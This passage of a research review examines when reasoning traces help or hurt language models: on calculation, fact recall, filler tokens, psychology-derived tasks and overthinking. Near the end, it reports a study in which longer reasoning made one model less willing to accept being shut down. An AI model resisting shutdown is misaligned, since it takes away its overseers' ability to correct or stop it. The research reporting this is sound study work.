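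These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments, models trained on expressions with up to 15 numbers could handle 18 but no more, as *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) notes. The theorems also describe what happens as problems get longer and longer. A large model may have enough layers to do a short calculation without writing out any steps, so we can't tell from the theory whether a particular exam question needs a trace.

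### Linking facts that rarely appear together

Some problems have steps but no calculation. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example of the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has hardly seen.

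In probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose that each variable is either 0 or 1, and that B copies A with probability 0.9 and C copies B with probability 0.9. The chance that C equals A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, has no basis for a direct estimate and may say 0.5. If it goes through B, it can get close to 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, the indirect estimate is always less biased than the direct one.

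They also trained transformers on artificial data from networks of 100 variables, holding back some pairs of variables that strongly affect each other. Each training sample showed only some of the variables. When the samples grouped variables that were close together in the network, the trained models estimated the missing relationships more accurately if they generated intermediate variables first, even when they chose those variables themselves. When the samples weren't grouped this way, intermediate steps did not help.

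This extends the scratch-paper view from calculation to chains of facts, so a trace should help on some knowledge questions. It does not predict a gain on the question of who directed *Jaws*, because the film and its director are often mentioned together. The MuSiQue results are harder to reconcile with it, because the questions require chaining facts and the models Sprague and colleagues tested still gained nothing overall.

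### Reasoning as a series of smaller choices

A 2026 theory starts from the number of possible answers instead of the kind of step. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice among N options and derive a bound on the error that grows in proportion to N^(2/d). Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. A chain of thought replaces the one large choice with a path through a tree, with a smaller choice at each branching. If the steps offer m₁, m₂, … options, the bound becomes proportional to

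m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …, where m₁ × m₂ × … = N

When d = 4, each term is a square root. A direct choice among 10,000 answers has a relative error of √10,000 = 100. Four successive choices among ten options cover the same 10,000 answers with a relative error of 4 × √10 ≈ 12.6. But if there are four answers, choosing directly gives √4 = 2, while two choices between two options give 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8, so splitting the task increases the error. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about 7 in this example. When steps already have fewer options than that, Nadgir and colleagues predict that further thinking does harm.

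Small transformers trained on artificial trees behaved as predicted. Extra steps hurt when each step had few options and helped when it had many. The researchers also measured how uncertain Qwen3-32B was about each next token. Its uncertainty was about a tenth as high along worked solutions to GSM8K problems as on ordinary Wikipedia text. When it had to answer the same problems immediately, it was about as uncertain as on Wikipedia.

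It is hard to decide what N is for a real question. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, long traces removed 30 percent of the errors on SST2, where each film review is either positive or negative. With only two possible labels, there should be nothing to gain from splitting the choice. N may not be the number of labels, though. A physics question with four options can require the model to find one value among thousands before it looks at the options. But if N depends on how the model gets to its answer, it can't be determined from the question alone, and it is hard to use the theory to predict which tasks will gain. Nadgir and colleagues say that the theory may not cover creative writing, where there is no small set of right answers.

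### When the chain gets too long

Problems with more steps do not always gain more from traces, though they might be expected to if traces help because problems have steps. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found that this expectation can fail badly. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false, and fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on them. Some models learned to write the proof before the verdict, and others to give the verdict immediately. All of them were trained on the shorter half of the proofs and tested on statements with longer ones.

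The statements came in four sets. Two were broad, with many different statements that mostly had fairly short proofs. The other two were narrow, with little variety. One of the narrow sets was also very deep. It used variants of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons). Proofs of these statements in propositional logic can be exponentially long.

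The models that wrote proofs usually did better on the broad sets, especially the larger models, but the models that answered directly did better on the narrow sets, by as much as 50 points for a 7B model on the pigeonhole statements. The same pattern appeared in all three families.

The proof-writing models lost because, on deep problems, they often failed to finish the proof and never gave a verdict. They generally reached fewer wrong verdicts than the models that answered directly. Direct answering also had an advantage specific to narrow sets, where a pattern in the training statements is more likely to hold for the test statements. In the plain pigeonhole principle, for example, comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes gives the verdict, while a formal proof takes many more steps to reach it.

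Tong and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a simpler task, where a one-layer transformer has to decide whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. As they added chains, the direct model's accuracy on distances longer than those in training fell steeply, while the model that listed a chain's symbols first was unaffected. Longer chains instead favored the direct model. When they doubled the network's width, the direct model could learn chains twice as long, but the listing model only about 1.4 times as long. They attribute this to long lists diluting the one relevant symbol among many irrelevant ones.

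These results don't contradict the serial-computation theorems, which show that a model can solve long problems by writing steps, not that a trained model will do so reliably. The results do limit the simple version of the scratch-paper view, but they may not apply fully to reasoning models. Tong and colleagues trained their models to copy fixed formal proofs, including the proof search's dead ends. A reasoning model trained with verifiable rewards can develop its own methods, and might learn to solve pigeonhole problems by counting.

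### From prompted models to trained ones

The strongest objection to Sprague and colleagues' evidence is that it comes from prompted models. Training with verifiable rewards might make reasoning traces useful on tasks where prompted traces did not help. Sprague and colleagues left this possibility open and called for work on models with more training in chain of thought.

The "direct" answers of prompted models can also contain reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. They then tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters. When told to give only the final answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43 percent of mathematics questions. To get answers without reasoning, the researchers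 wrote the opening of each answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

The difference was largest in the results that matter most for this view. On MATH-500, a chain-of-thought prompt gave Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, a gain of 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request and 16.0 points over its forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, the gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points. The larger gains show that strong models still need written steps, though the smaller ones might suggest that they hardly do. On HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain across the open models was only 0.7 points.

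This problem affects Sprague and colleagues' own experiments less, because they checked that answers to the direct prompt came early in the output on average. Their survey of other papers had no such check. It probably understates the gains on mathematics, in which case the true contrast with other tasks would be larger. It could also hide some gains on other tasks, although the HotpotQA result shows no sign of a large one.

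For models trained to reason, Zhang and colleagues' comparison confirms that mathematics gains most. Whether other tasks gain nothing is less clear. Three of their datasets also appear in Sprague and colleagues' experiments, where prompted models scored about the same with and without steps. The gains from a long trace on those three, in points, were:

| Dataset | Distilled Qwen, 32B | Distilled Qwen, 14B | Qwen3-8B | Distilled Llama, 8B | Distilled Qwen, 7B |
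|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| SIQA | −0.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The two larger models' results match the 2024 finding. They had little room to improve on the ARC sets, but the 32B model had plenty on the social questions in SIQA. Its score there fell slightly, from 79.6 percent in the short condition, where it wrote 39 tokens, to 78.8 percent in the long one, where it wrote 488.

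The two smaller distilled models gained 5 to 14 points, which the scratch-paper view does not predict. Part of this gain may come from the unfamiliar format of the one-line trace. Qwen3-8B, which had also been trained on empty traces, gained much less than the other two small models on all three sets, but gained almost 3 points on two of them.

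## The view that reasoning helps a model recall what it knows

Zhang and colleagues found small gains on trivia, which are hard to explain if a trace is only scratch paper. Another view is that a trace also helps a model recall facts stored in its weights. Models can name the director of *Jaws* without a trace, so this view also predicts little gain on that question. It does predict gains on obscure facts, and on facts that the training texts present differently from the question, even when the question requires no intermediate steps.

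Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies by overlapping teams at Google Research. One measured how many facts models store but fail to produce, and the other tested how a reasoning trace helps models recall such facts.

### Facts that a direct question misses

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name and had it continue the text. In a second version, the passage ended with a question instead. They sampled eight answers to each version with thinking off, and counted the fact as encoded if more than half the answers to either version were right.

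Then they asked about the same fact without the passage. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered four questions correctly. Two ask directly for the bassist, in different words, and two are reverse questions that name Paterson and ask for the band.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with thinking. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. But as the models grew, a larger share of their remaining failures involved facts they had encoded.

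Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In the table below, rare facts come from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and popular facts from the most-read fifth. All percentages are shares of encoded facts.

| Model and type of fact or question | Recalled without thinking | Points added by thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 |
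| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | 12 |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | 19 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts, only 5 points below its share for popular ones, so its trouble with rare facts was mostly in recalling them. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were about as easy as direct ones, so the models could recognize answers they couldn't produce. A multiple-choice test may therefore understate how much a trace helps recall.

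The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoded and known facts, though, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each test or question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99 percent of the time, but all four questions only 66 percent of the time. If thinking raised the chance for each question to 97 percent, the model would pass all four 89 percent of the time. A 7-point improvement per question would therefore appear as a 23-point increase in the share of known facts. The GPT-5 rows in the table are less affected because each requires passing only two questions, and GPT-5 still missed 17 percent of the encoded facts when asked directly.

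### A hundred attempts at each question

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. They used two closed-book sets of 1,000 questions each. SimpleQA-Verified has realistic questions about obscure facts. The EntityQuestions set uses four templates, asking for a work's author, a person's spouse, an artist's music label or a product's manufacturer. They chose these templates because each has many possible answers, making guessing hard.

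They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If n samples for a question include c right ones, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. For example, if 2 of 5 answers are right, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of answers, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain no right answer. So pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, while pass@1 is 0.4, the ordinary accuracy. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

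Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the gap often widened as k grew. Pass@k nearly doubled in some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should shrink with more attempts, because the model would eventually produce the same answers without thinking. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers that are otherwise effectively out of reach. Research on mathematics and programming has usually found that gains at small k disappear at large k, but it has mostly compared models before and after reasoning training rather than one model with and without thinking.

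To summarize each comparison in one number, they calculated the relative improvement at every k from 1 to 100 and took a weighted average, using k itself as the weight:

Ω = (1 × g₁ + 2 × g₂ + … + 100 × g₁₀₀) / (1 + 2 + … + 100)

Here gₖ is the difference in pass@k between thinking on and off, divided by pass@k with thinking off. If the only values of k were 1 and 2, with g₁ = 20 percent and g₂ = 40 percent, Ω would be (1 × 20 + 2 × 40) / 3, or about 33 percent.

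Ω is a poor measure of the benefit to someone who asks a question once, because values of k above 50 carry three quarters of the weight and pass@1 carries one part in 5,050. Ω also favors low starting points because it uses relative improvements. A five-point rise counts as a 50 percent improvement from a start of 10 percent, but only 8 percent from a start of 60. Gekhman and colleagues found that Ω was higher for weaker models and for SimpleQA-Verified, the harder set. They suggest that weaker models fail to access a larger share of their knowledge, but the use of relative improvements may explain some of the pattern.

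They also used Ω to test whether thinking helps by breaking questions into steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels questions that need reasoning or several steps. If breaking down the question were the main benefit, these complex questions should gain more than the simple ones, but there was no sign that they did. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the interval for complex questions included zero. However, 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one step, so the complex group was small and the test could have missed a moderate difference.

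### More varied answers or better recall

A higher pass@k doesn't always mean a model has recalled more. Suppose a model knows only that an event happened in one of 30 years and guesses among them at random. It has a 3 percent chance of being right on one attempt, but a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong year scores zero at every k. Thinking could therefore raise pass@100 just by making the guesses more varied.

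This is a particular concern for the Qwen3-32B result, because the two modes used different sampling settings. With thinking off, the software chose each token from the most likely tokens that together made up 80 percent of the probability, compared with 95 percent with thinking on. Alibaba recommends these settings, but the 80 percent cutoff rules out more of the unlikely answers that pass@100 is meant to detect. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the same settings in both modes, so this concern doesn't apply to its gains.

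Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking might raise scores on their own questions, and illustrated them with a question about where Oasis played their first show (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester).

- **Response diversity:** The model produces a wider range of answers, so it might be right in two of eight attempts instead of none.
- **Inference:** The model works out a likely answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there.
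- **Recall facilitation:** The model writes about the band's early history, and this brings out the stored fact.

More varied answers can increase the number of questions a model gets right at least once, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. Thinking increased both numbers in six Gemini and GPT models trained to think, so variety can't be the whole explanation in those models. Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, to reason step by step. The three larger ones then got more questions right at least once but became less consistent, which is what more varied guessing would produce.

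Inference is harder to rule out. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and no more than about 20 percent of those that were not encoded. This difference fits recall, but Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They favor recall mainly because the questions don't need several steps.

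Some independent evidence suggests that trained thinking and prompted reasoning have different effects. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with its built-in thinking on and off. Thinking raised its accuracy on three sets of single-step factual questions: from 50.9 to 60.1 percent on TriviaQA, from 30.8 to 33.8 on Natural Questions and from 19.6 to 22.3 on PopQA. When they prompted the older Qwen2.5-7B to reason, its scores on the same sets fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Both models also saw up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer, so this was not a pure test of recall. On four sets of multi-step questions, the effect of thinking on Qwen3-8B ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 26.4, so the number of steps predicted the gain poorly here too.

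### Filler in place of a trace

If thinking helps recall, the benefit could come from what the trace contains or from the extra computation alone. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with thinking off to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions.

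The model might do better in thinking mode for another reason, such as more training in that mode. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tried a trace with a single "Let me think," and the model consistently did worse with it than with the trace that repeated the phrase. Since neither trace contained any information, the difference must come from the length. They call this a computational buffer, meaning the model can use the extra forward passes to process the question further, regardless of what the tokens are.

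In one example, the model had to give the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. In its trace, the model only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single sentence. The buffer explanation predicts this pattern, but a single question with two such close answers could easily come out this way by chance.

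On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler improved results until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, but results declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched the real traces. We can't infer from this what happens when a real trace gets longer, since a longer real trace also adds content.

On a single attempt, however, filler came close to matching the model's own traces, which gave an accuracy of 27.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions. These figures leave out a few questions that a later analysis couldn't use. Filler therefore seems to produce most of the gain an ordinary user would see, though some of that gain may come from thinking mode rather than length. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the content of the trace, but they base this on pass@k, which also counts answers that appear only after many attempts.

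In earlier experiments, by contrast, filler did not help. Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots on school word problems. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports the same for eight multiple-choice tasks, including science exams and questions about common misconceptions. The researchers tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest written reasoning for each question, and accuracy never rose and sometimes fell slightly. But the written reasoning averaged only four sentences, so the filler was short too.

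Wei and colleagues' other control, in which the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, shows only that seeing worked examples in the prompt was not enough. They concluded that chain of thought must do more than activate knowledge, but the result doesn't rule out the recall view, because facts that a model writes after its answer can't help it find that answer. The control also used mathematics problems rather than factual questions.

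Training is one likely reason for the change. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero under a special rule. It reached 100 percent accuracy with dots before the answer and failed without them. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included worked solutions that split the problem into parts it could compute in parallel, rather than ordinary step-by-step solutions.

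In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a special pause token to the training text of a one-billion-parameter model. When they used the token in both initial training and later training for each task, the model improved on eight of nine tasks, including two sets of factual questions. When they added it only in the later stage, the results were mixed.

More recent models can use filler without special training for it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a sequence of numbers before the answer. The numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent on fairly easy competition problems. On arithmetic, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 43.2 to 56.8 percent, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2 to 31.8, and did not help GPT models from GPT-3.5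 to GPT-4.1. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler also helped a large open model recall a fact and add a number to it. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the effect on the MMLU and ARC exam sets depends on the model and the kind of filler.

Some of these tasks involve calculation, so they don't show that filler helps recall. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who tested filler on only one model. Pfau and colleagues explain that, in theory, filler lets a transformer do more work in parallel but not a longer series of dependent steps, so it can't replace a reasoning trace on problems like tracking shuffled cups. It could still help with recall if finding a fact mostly involves following many associations at once, but nobody has established that recall works this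 way.

### Related facts as cues

Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces for factual questions tended to list possible answers, plan searches or mention related facts, and rarely contained a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve. They named this effect factual priming, after the way one idea can remind people of related ones.

To test it, they used a language model to extract the facts from each trace, then removed any that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They supplied the remaining facts either in the prompt, with thinking turned off, or as a list that replaced the trace. Each version had a control in which meaningless text of similar length replaced the facts.

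The model did considerably better with each list of facts than with its control. With thinking off, a short list in the prompt recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. When the list replaced the trace, the model did even better, and on EntityQuestions it performed as well as with the full trace while using far fewer tokens.

The filter allowed a fact to mention the answer as long as it didn't connect the answer to the question, so the list could still have given the model a hint. Gekhman and colleagues then removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still clearly helped more than the meaningless text. This stricter test is the best evidence for priming, because the model had to supply the answer itself.

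In one example, researchers asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

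This example also fits the scratch-paper view, because finding the tenth king involves putting kings in order and counting them. Once the model has listed the first nine, it only needs to recall who came after the ninth, and texts about Nepal probably mention that more often than they number the kings. The two views overlap on questions like this and the one about the climate of France's capital. They differ more on EntityQuestions, where related facts helped even though asking for someone's spouse involves no obvious intermediate fact.

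### False facts in the trace

A model that recalls facts as cues can also get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in all 100 traces for each question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They excluded traces with no facts or with facts that the checker couldn't judge.

| Dataset | Right answers after clean traces | Right answers after traces with a false fact |
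|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it probably mislabeled some obscure but true facts. The researchers agreed with all 20 labels they checked by hand.

Difficult questions could also produce more false facts and more wrong answers, without the false facts causing the wrong answers. To allow for this, Gekhman and colleagues compared hallucinated traces with clean ones for the same question. They used questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and left out those the model always got right or always got wrong. They plotted each remaining question's accuracy after hallucinated traces against its accuracy after clean ones and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the line should have a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified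 and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

This suggests a much smaller effect than the table does. If the EntityQuestions line passes through zero, a question with 70 percent accuracy after clean traces would have about 60 percent after hallucinated ones. Most of the 39-point difference in the table would then come from the difficulty of the questions.

Even the smaller effect is uncertain, because random error in the clean-trace accuracies also flattens the line. Suppose false facts have no effect, true accuracy averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, and each question has only 10 clean traces. The expected slope would then be 0.85, about what Gekhman and colleagues found. With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.97. Many questions probably had well over 10 clean traces, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the slopes alone can't show how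 much of the effect is real.

A model that knows little about a subject might also get both the related facts and the answer wrong, without the false facts causing the wrong answer. The researchers did not insert false facts into clean traces to see whether the answers changed, which would have been a more direct test.

Whatever the cause, false facts in a reasoning trace are a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that keeps only traces with at least one fact and no false ones. Accuracy rose from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. Keeping every trace that contained facts, correct or not, gave 30.2 and 58.4 percent, so about half or more of the improvement came from requiring facts at all. A system that can search the web to check these facts could look up the answer instead. The researchers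 suggest using the checks in training, to reward models for recalling correct facts.

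## The view that deliberation harms judgements best made directly

A third view is that a trace on an unsuitable task can make the answer worse, whereas on the first two views it mostly wastes tokens. People recognize a face by overall impression, and they sometimes recognize it less well after describing it in words. The description covers features that have names, such as hair color, and leaves out much of what makes the face recognizable. If a trace works the same way, a model that first describes its input will answer from the description instead of from a better signal in the input itself.

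Zhang and colleagues found that average accuracy fell in only 8 of their 85 model-dataset pairs, which gives this view little support. But they used standard test sets, whereas most of the evidence of harm comes from tasks that researchers chose or designed to produce it.

### Tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models with and without a chain-of-thought prompt on six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words. Reasoning fairly consistently hurt the models' performance on three of the six.

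The first uses an artificial grammar, a small set of rules that generates strings of letters. People who have seen some of the strings can often tell whether a new one belongs, even though they can't state the rules. In some experiments, though not all, they do worse if they have to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars and 4,400 problems, each with 15 example strings and one new string. Half the new strings broke the grammar by a single letter, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

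| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

Three other Llama models lost about 2 points each. The largest drop on this task, 36.3 points, is between two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7 percent, while GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0 percent. The subset seems to have been unusually easy for GPT-4o, because its score on a random sample of that size should be within about 3 points of the 87.5 percent it scored on the full set. But the change of model explains little of the gap, since Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o scored 62.5 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt, against the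 same 94.0 percent without one.

In the second task, a model was shown a face and had to pick the same person from five candidates. All the faces matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye color and hair, so those traits could not be used to tell them apart. All six models did worse with a chain of thought. GPT-4o fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8 to 94.8 percent. The two weakest models scored below chance either way, so their results are weak evidence.

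The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique license plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the whole list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight right out of ten, the score it would get by relying on that one feature, even though the feedback already in its prompt contained every correct label. This failure differs somewhat from the other two because looking up a license plate doesn't involve an overall impression. Here, reasoning did harm by replacing a simple lookup with a general rule.

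### Where the human parallel failed

On the other three tasks, reasoning hurts people but did not consistently hurt models. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o improved from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of such statements when it reasoned first, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, while models are trained on a great deal of it.

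Another task was to judge how much water a cup needs so that it spills at the same angle as a second cup. People do better when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of movement to draw on, and chain of thought made no significant difference. The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People can't hold all the features in memory, but a model has the whole list in its prompt and can add up the good and bad points. With chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81 to 95 percent on the easiest version. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

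So psychology predicted harm correctly for half the tasks. To check whether this was better than picking tasks at random, Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from 378 comparisons in Sprague and colleagues' data, and none had as large an average fall as their own 50 comparisons. The test overstates the certainty because it treats the 50 comparisons as independent, although they come from only six tasks. Some of the human findings are also uncertain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a registered replication of the face experiment in which the effect was near its original size with the original timing, but only a fraction of that size when people described the face immediately after seeing it.

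All these models date from 2024, and only o1-preview was trained to write long reasoning traces. There seems to be no direct retest on newer models. The closest follow-up is *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias measure patterns absorbed without explicit rules, as artificial grammar tests do. If reasoning disrupted all such patterns, it should affect social and non-social associations alike, but the researchers found that it affected them differently.

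### Longer reasoning on problems with a trap

Liu and colleagues mostly compared some reasoning with none. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked whether more reasoning can be worse than less. They tested nine reasoning models, all since superseded, and identified five ways the models failed when they reasoned for longer.

| Failure | Task | Models most affected |
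|---|---|---|
| Distraction by irrelevant information | Counting two objects | Claude models |
| Overfitting to a familiar framing | A trivial question that resembles a famous paradox | OpenAI's o-series |
| A shift from reasonable assumptions to spurious correlations | Predicting students' grades | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini |
| Loss of focus in deduction | Logic-grid puzzles | All |
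| Stronger expression of worrying traits | Questions about being shut down | Claude Sonnet 4 |

In a typical counting question, someone has an apple and an orange, and the model must work out how many fruits there are despite irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with long traces its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80 percent when it was code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but it did worse on questions that resemble a famous problem, such as one that gives the chance of a shared birthday among the people in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distractions raised its accuracy on these questions, apparently because they made the famous problem harder to recognize.

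Gema and colleagues varied length in two ways: they asked for larger or smaller reasoning budgets, and they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent for its shortest answers to 30 percent for its longest, but it showed no such fall when the budget changed. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell clearly with length in the ranked answers, but the results with budgets were mixed. An attempt that has already gone wrong may run long because the model keeps trying to resolve a contradiction, in which case the error causes the length. Changing the budget therefore gives better evidence of whether length causes errors, although the models followed the budgets only loosely.

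*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that with misleading documents in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model tested. Without those documents, longer answers did better on two benchmarks and worse on two others. The study ranked five answers by length, so it can't show whether the extra length was a cause of the errors or a symptom.

Grade prediction fits the view best. Each model estimated a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time is by far the best predictor; its correlation with grades is 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict little. But Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with a larger reasoning budget. The puzzles don't fit the view at all, because a logic grid can't be solved from an overall impression.

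The shutdown questions have no correct answer, so they measure a change in attitude. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 percent. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic word problems, including one with irrelevant information added.

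### Repetition, circular reasoning and over-explanation

Critics of long traces often call all of them "overthinking", but the word covers several behaviors with different effects on the answer.

| Behavior | What the trace contains | How to measure it | How it could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same solution again, by the same method | Count the solutions and group them by method | A slip in a later solution replaces a right answer |
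| Circular reasoning | A return to an idea or doubt already considered, without settling it | Mark each return to an earlier idea | The model reaches its token limit or settles on an answer arbitrarily |
| Over-explanation | More detail than the question needs | Compare the length with that of a shorter sufficient answer | Irrelevant details affect the conclusion |

Each of them can also waste tokens without changing the answer. Repetition has been measured best. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They split each output into solutions, which are stretches of text that each reach an explicit answer. Asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first took 39 tokens and was right. They measure efficiency as the share of tokens up to the first correct answer,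 here 39 / 901, or 4.3 percent.

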